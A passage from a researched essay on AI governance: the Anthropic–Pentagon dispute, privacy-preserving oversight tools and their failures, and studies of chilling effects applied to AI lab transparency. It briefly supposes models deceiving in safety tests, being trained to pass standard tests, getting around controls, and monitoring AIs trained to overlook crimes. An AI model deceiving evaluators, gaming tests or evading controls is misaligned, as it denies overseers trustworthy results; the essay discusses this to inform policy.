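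The courts have disagreed about this. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

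Elected governments have a fair claim to decide how their armies use technology, and few people would want a company to set defence policy. But if the law allows agencies to buy and analyse almost anything, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles left. It is a weak obstacle, because OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of the break with Anthropic, and other companies have now seen what can happen to a supplier that refuses.

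### Records about labs are also records about people

Monitoring can also harm the people who work at monitored companies. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and asked what their organisations recorded about those systems and why. Most records had an innocent purpose, such as finding faults. But 47% of respondents said their organisations also used them to monitor or improve staff performance, and 41% said the records contained information about users. Only 18% considered the reuse of data a concern.

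The paper's title refers to how people reorganise their work so that a computer can record it. The records then change how people behave, and managers respond by changing what is recorded. When companies began using badge swipes to count days in the office, some employees swiped in and went home. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours, which meant also tracking when people left.

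In a survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 of the 100 respondents said that staff had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of data to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. Another mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". But 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. The survey recruited people online from many industries, so these figures may not apply to frontier labs.

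Plan A's public log would include what researchers did on the data centre's computers. A lab could use it to rank its engineers by how many experiments they ran, and a rival could use it to decide whom to hire. A government could search it for employees who had been reading about whistleblowing. The next section considers how people censor themselves when they expect such uses. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt policies against using such records to monitor workers. For an AI agreement, I would put the ban in the treaty or the law, because an employer has an incentive to break its own policy.

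Users would be less exposed to the public than staff would be, because the plan in *Total research transparency would be nice* would shield customer data from both researchers and the public. The main danger to users comes from the companies and governments that run the system.

### Answering a question without handing over the data

**Structured transparency** means designing a flow of information so that it answers an agreed question and reveals nothing else. *Feedback on the draft Delegated Regulation on data access*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, gives the example of researchers who want to know whether TikTok's video feed harms teenagers' mental health. They need only a table of results, which a computer can calculate from ten million videos without showing them the videos.

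*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Andrew Trask and colleagues, divides the problem into five parts. People who query the data shouldn't see it in raw form, and they shouldn't be able to work it out from the answer. They need to know that the data is genuine and that the computer did the right calculation. Finally, somebody has to control who can change the rules.

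Several tools can help.

| Tool | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Runs a program in a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read, and certifies which program it is | Someone with physical access may break the seal |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Shows that a statement is true without revealing the evidence | Still immature for large AI models |
| Multiparty computation | Lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data | The result can give the data away |
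| Audit log open to the watched | Shows people who has looked at their records | Misses any search made outside the logged system |

Multiparty computation can be quite simple. Suppose three labs want to know their total number of serious incidents without revealing their own numbers. A lab that had seven splits the figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 12, −9 and 4. It keeps one and gives one to each of the other labs, which do the same with their own figures. Each lab then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the result, and the three results add up to the total. But if the total is 12, two labs that had one and four incidents can share their figures and work out that the third had seven.

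Estonia already has a version of the audit log. Residents can see online which public bodies have looked them up in many government databases.

### One search from start to finish

In *Security without Dystopia*, published in AI Prospects, the engineer Eric Drexler sketches how such tools could find terrorists without mass surveillance. An AI would examine rich data inside a secure boundary but could report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions about particular cases and would need strong evidence to see more.

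Suppose a government wants to know whether anyone is using a company's AI to design a dangerous virus. The company has 100 million users, and 20 of them are doing so. (The numbers here are invented to show how the steps work.)

1. The government, the company and an independent court agree on the question. They also agree that the system may report no more than 2,000 accounts a year, and only an account number and a level of severity for each.
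2. An approved AI reads the conversations in a sealed facility. Inspectors compare a random sample with hashes recorded earlier, to make sure that the company hasn't swapped any of them for harmless ones.
3. The AI catches 18 of the 20 plotters. It also wrongly flags one innocent user in 100,000, which makes 1,000 people. Only the 1,018 account numbers and their severity levels leave the facility.
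4. Investigators ask a narrow follow-up question about each account, such as whether the user tried to order DNA. The answers clear 950 of the innocent people.
5. The court lets investigators read the relevant conversations of the remaining 68.
6. After a fixed delay, the 50 innocent people in that group find out that officials read their messages, and can complain.

Officials would have read the conversations of 68 people instead of 100 million, though two plotters would have escaped. States could use the same approach to check each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run calculations on private data. Amodo, a company that develops verification equipment, recommends in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* agreeing on a few claims that outsiders can check without seeing model weights or customer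 data.

Part of this may soon be in commercial use. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to catch dangers that show only across several interactions. Its existing checks for zero-data-retention customers look at each interaction separately and can miss such dangers, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Under the new system, the customer controls the encrypted storage and receives the full alerts, while OpenAI sees only their category and severity unless the customer shares more, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI offers new privacy protection in Zero Data Retention for its AI* (2026). OpenAI will still keep images that may show child sexual abuse, which it has to report by law.

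This should work well when a business wants to catch an employee misusing its account. It is less useful when the customer itself is planning the misuse, because OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, while the details go to the customer. Anthropic has confirmed a related plan. Since June it has required businesses using Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, and it now intends to let those with zero-retention policies store the data on their own servers or with certain cloud companies.

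### What the tools can't prevent

A limit on the number of reports prevents mass surveillance but not persecution. If a government secretly changed the monitoring to look for people planning labour strikes instead of people making viruses, 2,000 reports a year would be more than enough to identify the organisers. The FBI's COINTELPRO programme harmed domestic political groups with 2,370 actions over 15 years.

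The seals can also fail. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue broke secure enclaves on recent Intel and AMD servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machines, which governments would have under Plan A. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes having separate machines repeat and cross-check the calculations, to avoid relying on any one chip. That protects each state from the other, but it wouldn't protect the public if both states wanted to read people's conversations. The AI that reads the conversations would need checking too, since someone could train it to ignore one party's crimes or exaggerate another's.

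A government can also change the rules openly. The United States promised to keep answers to the 1940 census confidential. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress lifted that protection, and the Census Bureau helped the army find the neighbourhoods where Japanese Americans lived so that the army could force them into camps. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson later found that in 1943 the bureau also gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of individual Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

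Drexler suggests splitting the keys to sensitive data so that several parties have to agree before anyone can unlock it. If a Dutch court and a South Korean regulator each held a key, the US and Chinese governments couldn't change what is asked of the data without their agreement. The Netherlands and South Korea make equipment that the chip industry depends on, so they might be able to insist on holding keys. But the data centres would still be in the US and China, and the keys wouldn't stop either government from sending soldiers into the ones on its territory.

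Deleting data protects people even from a later government that ignores the rules, just as zero retention protected some OpenAI customers from the court order. But it would also destroy evidence of a plot spread over months of separate conversations. A compromise would be to keep conversations for only a few weeks, giving investigators some time to spot a pattern and leaving a new government much less to search.

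## How do people behave when they know they are watched?

Monitoring can do harm even if nobody misuses the records. The nurse in Ohio may decide not to ask an AI about her strike, and an engineer at an AI lab may decide not to write down that a safety test worries her. These are **chilling effects**, in which people give up lawful speech, reading or dissent because someone may be watching. They weaken democracy when they affect the public, and inside a lab they could also undermine safety, because open records are much less useful if people keep their doubts out of them.

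### Measuring what people didn't do

Researchers can count the articles people read but not the ones they avoided. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote a classic account of chilling effects in 1978, admitted that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". American courts have also been sceptical. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to army surveillance because it held that feeling chilled didn't count as a specific harm.

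Surveys are the easiest way to look for the effect of being watched. In November 2013, 28% of the American writers who answered a PEN survey said they had censored themselves because of Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance. But worried people may be more likely to answer such a survey, and people don't always behave as they say they do.

A better study records what people do before and after something makes them more aware of surveillance. It also needs a comparison group that this awareness shouldn't affect, to check whether behaviour was changing for other reasons. Ideally, the researcher decides at random who gets reminded about surveillance. Snowden's leaks in June 2013 were a useful test, though not a randomised one, because they suddenly changed what the public knew about surveillance that had been going on for years.

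### Wikipedia after Snowden

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, before and after the June 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance. The topics came from a list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average monthly views were 19.5% lower after the leaks.

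Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, to separate a sudden drop from a gradual decline. He left out the article on Hamas, whose traffic soared during two wars in Gaza. Views of the other 47 articles fell by just under 25% in June 2013. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the leaks, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 a month.

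But views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell that June, so Penney compared the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles with articles on related subjects that were less likely to worry readers.

| Wikipedia articles | Immediate fall in views, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| Terrorism (the 30 most sensitive) | 26% |
| Domestic security | 19% |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power grids | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

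The domestic security figure weakens Penney's case because it is close to the figure for terrorism. He points out that the fall in domestic security views wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two falls differed. His case is stronger after correcting for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, which makes the fall 25% for terrorism and 7% for domestic security.

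The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's care but notes that he counted only desktop views, while readers were switching to phones. That switch could explain some of the long decline, but not why the security and infrastructure articles showed no similar change in trend.

The harshest criticism came from Alan Salzberg, a statistician the US Justice Department hired when Wikipedia's parent organisation sued the National Security Agency. In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he points out that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the leaks. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may have caused the peak. He also found no lasting decline when he extended the data to 2018.

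Salzberg was working for one side of a lawsuit and didn't offer a better model, but his point about timing is serious. I think Penney's results are reasonable evidence of a short-term chilling effect of uncertain size, but weak evidence of a lasting one.

### Searches that might cause trouble

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) examined Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries during 2013. Some of the terms came from a Department of Homeland Security list, some were merely embarrassing, and 50 were among Google's most popular searches that year. Nearly 6,000 people each rated one term on measures including how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government.

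After the leaks, searches for the terms most likely to cause such trouble fell by roughly 10%, with a larger drop in the United States than elsewhere. Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with a friend. When Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for 2012, as if the leaks had happened that June, they found no effect, so the drop probably wasn't seasonal.

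The comparison may exaggerate the gap between safe and risky terms. Google compiled its list of popular searches at the end of 2013, so the list may have favoured terms that became popular in the second half of the year, and the test on 2012 wouldn't reveal this. The size of the effect also varies between versions of the research, and Penney cites 5%. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called it "a wild exaggeration" to report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, but accepted that there had been a small, definite change.

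### Newer experiments

Two experiments published in 2026 used random assignment, so they are better evidence about cause and effect. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news items over six weeks. For each item, participants had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned data collection. For example, the ordinary version of one article described a new abortion ban in some American states, while the other version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared that prosecutors could use the data.

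After reading the surveillance versions of the articles, participants' comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable searching for information on the topic fell by 13%, and their odds of disclosing something personal fell by 23%. These effects are small, and the articles may have frightened people for reasons other than surveillance. Participants who happened to get more of the surveillance articles over the six weeks weren't consistently less comfortable than the others, so it isn't clear that the effects build up.

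*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where repression is a real danger. Reminding people that the government could see their online activity lowered the response rate to politically sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The rate fell by 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among those who didn't. The effect on the people who know most about politics can therefore be larger than the average.

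Karpa also assured some participants that encryption would protect their answers, but the assurance made no detectable difference. A promise of confidentiality may do little for people who already distrust whoever is watching.

### Do people hold back from chatbots?

People often tell chatbots private things even when they have reason to worry about privacy. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) describes women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Some feared that the government could subpoena conversations about abortion, yet participants still shared sensitive details. The chatbots' follow-up questions made the exchange feel like talking to an attentive partner. Most participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) did nothing to protect their privacy, though a few avoided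 voice conversations because they found it too easy to get carried away.

People may react differently to being watched when the subject is political. One person in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) feared that the AI company would report them for expressing political dissatisfaction to an AI partner.

These studies mostly relied on people who already used chatbots, so they can't measure how many others stayed away out of fear. They also describe services that people associate with companies, whereas under Plan A users would know that their requests ran in data centres with government monitoring equipment. The experiments in Switzerland and Kazakhstan suggest that news of one abuse could make people more cautious, at least for a while.

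### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best evidence about experts comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the group of central bankers that sets American interest rates. Staff recorded its meetings to help them write the minutes. Most members thought the tapes were later erased, but the Federal Reserve had kept typed transcripts since 1976. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed this under pressure from Congress in October 1993, and the committee soon agreed to publish transcripts with a five-year delay.

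This created a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's circumstances much as a researcher might. Economists can compare what the members said when they thought nobody would read it with what they said once they knew anyone could.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage used transcripts of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting meetings to measure how often members voiced disagreement with Alan Greenspan's interest rate proposals. They counted spoken disagreement because members often criticised a proposal and then voted for it anyway. Members became less likely to disagree aloud after 1993, when the Fed decided to publish the transcripts.

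*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) looks for both benefits and harms from publicity. Committee members might prepare better because they don't want to look ignorant, an effect the economists call *discipline*. They might also avoid unusual opinions, which is called *conformity*.

The economists used a computer program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. One group might include "wages", "prices" and "inflation". The program treated each group as a topic and estimated how much of each speech concerned it, without anyone having to read and label the speech. The economists could then measure how many topics a member covered and how closely the member's choice of topics matched Greenspan's.

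Comparing speeches before and after 1993 wouldn't be enough, because the economy changed too. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more. Suppose newer members went from citing ten figures per meeting to 16, while experienced members went from 12 to 14. The economists would subtract the experienced members' increase of two from the newer members' increase of six, and attribute the remaining four to publicity. (These numbers are invented.)

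They found both effects. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, which members could prepare for, the newer members covered more topics and used more data. When the committee turned to what to do, the newer members joined in less and kept closer to Greenspan's topics.

Hansen and colleagues judged the net result by measuring whether the topics a member raised later turned up in other members' speeches. Newer members became more influential by this measure, which suggests that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity. But analysing speeches can't detect objections that nobody voiced, and influence over what other members discuss doesn't prove that the committee set better interest rates.

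Some disagreements may also have moved out of the meetings. The economist Calomiris (2020) argues that members settle embarrassing ones beforehand. The committee includes governors, who work in Washington, and the presidents of regional banks. According to Calomiris' figures, governors cast 204 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993, or about 5.5 a year, but only four in the next 20 years. The presidents' dissents fell much less, from about 4.6 a year to 3.6.

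The transcripts can't be the whole explanation, because votes were already public and the transcripts covered both groups. Perhaps governors could agree more easily in private because they worked in the same building. If so, an outsider reading the transcripts would see a more united committee without knowing whether its members had really agreed.

### Behind the factory curtain

Privacy can help people work better even when they have nothing embarrassing to hide. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Ethan Bernstein (2012) studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China whose open layout let managers see every production line. Three students took jobs there without revealing that they were researchers. Their colleagues taught them faster ways to do the work, but switched back to the official method whenever a manager approached. Explaining an improvement to the manager would have taken time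 and might have caused trouble.

Bernstein then put curtains around four randomly chosen lines and compared them with 28 others. The workers could still see their teammates, but managers couldn't easily watch them. After the first week, the curtained teams produced 10 to 15% more defect-free units an hour, and they kept that lead over the other lines for the rest of the five-month experiment. The workers could swap tasks, try out ideas and fix small problems without performing for managers.

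Four lines in one factory are a small sample, and the workers behind the curtains may have enjoyed the special treatment. But a boost to morale from this would probably have faded within five months.

The factory's managers could still count what came out, and they would soon have known if a secret shortcut had ruined the phones. But an AI lab team that skips a safety check may produce a model that looks just as good, so managers and auditors can't rely on the finished product to reveal the problem.

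### What would change inside an AI lab?

The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that Plan A's public log would make researchers prepare better. An engineer who expected critics at other labs to read her safety case would have good reason to check its assumptions and explain her evidence.

But the log could also lead to the safety theatre that the AI 2040 plan warns about. Suppose one company runs a hard test and reports that its model deceived people in 4% of trials. A competitor runs an easier test and reports no deception, although its model would have deceived people in 10% of trials on the harder test. The more careful company looks worse, so it has a reason to choose the easier test next time.

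Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every company to run the difficult test. The results would then be 4% and 10%, so the more careful company would benefit from the rule. But companies could train their models to pass a standard test. Researchers also find new problems by trying tests that nobody requires, and publicity would be most likely to discourage those tests.

Medicine offers a partial solution. Since about 2000, researchers running large American trials have had to register in advance what they plan to measure, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials on heart disease funded by one American institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 57% reported a significant benefit, compared with 8% of the 25 published later. Other changes may have contributed to the drop. AI labs could register important tests in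 advance too, though this wouldn't help with tests they never planned.

People might also take sensitive discussions off the record. Google, which runs a leading AI lab, has shown how this can happen. During antitrust cases about its app store and search engine, courts learned that many internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless employees turned on the history. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that Google had failed to preserve chats it should have kept. In 2024 another judge wrote that Google had trained its employees not to create bad evidence.

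Public logs could discourage AI researchers from putting their concerns in writing, as fear of lawsuits did at Google. Researchers would still need the data centre's computers to train a model, so it would be hard to keep the code out of the log. But they could discuss the model's safety in person, leaving the public with a detailed record of what the company did and little information about who had objected.

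Lab employees have asked for protection as well as openness. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a right to warn about the dangers of AI. Six withheld their names. The signatories said confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking and some of them feared retaliation. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with their company's board, regulators and an independent organisation.

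This matters for embedded assessors because companies have discussed having their own employees watch the assessors at work. An engineer is less likely to criticise her manager's safety case to an assessor if a colleague is taking notes for the company. She might give the official answer, just as the factory workers went back to the official method when managers came near. METR's experience with lawyers reviewing companies' written answers suggests the same problem. Assessors should therefore be able to talk to staff alone, and the company shouldn't learn who told them what.

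Logs might not silence AI researchers. Body cameras had little measurable effect on police in Washington, and people can get used to being recorded. AI researchers can also find new jobs more easily than most factory workers, so they may be less afraid to speak openly. Nobody has yet compared similar lab teams with and without open logs. A company could do this fairly cheaply before a treaty made the logs compulsory.

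### Publishing later

The Federal Reserve's transcripts stay secret for five years, and both research teams still found more conformity. Even a long delay evidently doesn't remove the fear of looking foolish, though it does give people time to think before the public sees their mistakes. A delay that long would also be useless for stopping a dangerous training run, since the model might be obsolete by the time anyone read about it.

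Shorter delays have worked well for software flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, usually gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. Companies took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. The deadline puts pressure on a company but gives it a chance to protect its users before the flaw is made public.

AI labs could use a similar rule for exploratory safety tests. A researcher could investigate a worrying result in private for 90 days, after which it would become public whether or not the company had fixed the problem. Auditors should see the result immediately, because a dangerous model could do a lot of damage in three months. The evidence from software shows that deadlines can speed up repairs, but not that they make researchers more willing to look for problems.

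### Publishing results but not conversations

Another approach is to publish what people did and measured while keeping their discussions private. The Bank of England chose something like this after a review in 2014. It publishes transcripts of its rate-setters' decision meetings after eight years, but not of their earlier discussions. Similarly, American air accident investigators can publish flight data and the relevant parts of a cockpit transcript, but the law stops them from releasing the audio.

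Bernstein's experiment is the best evidence for this design, because the factory kept counting each team's output while the curtains hid how the team worked. For an AI lab, I would publish code and test results promptly and keep drafts and arguments within the team, but let auditors see them if something went wrong. The weakness is that a warning often first appears in an argument. If an engineer predicted a disaster in a private message and her manager overruled her, the published results might show nothing unusual until it was too late.

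### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Aviation has a way to get such warnings shared. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about how low they could fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

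The aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The regulator generally won't punish a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

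Denmark provides clearer evidence that protection encourages people to report. A law passed in 2001 gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protected them from punishment for most mistakes they reported. Their organisation received about 15 reports the year before the scheme began and more than 900 in its first year. Controllers are unlikely to have made 60 times as many mistakes, so most of the increase probably came from greater willingness to report them. The increase doesn't prove that flying became safer, but it gave the organisation a chance to fix problems it might not otherwise have known about.

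A scheme for AI could let any employee report a near miss, such as a model that got around its controls without causing harm. The organisation that received the report shouldn't have the power to punish the employee or the company, and it should warn other labs quickly. California's incident reports don't serve the same purpose because they go to a state office that helps enforce the law.

Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft, but a lab may have only a dozen people working on its largest training run. If an employee's report were detailed enough to help another company, their manager might be able to work out who wrote it.
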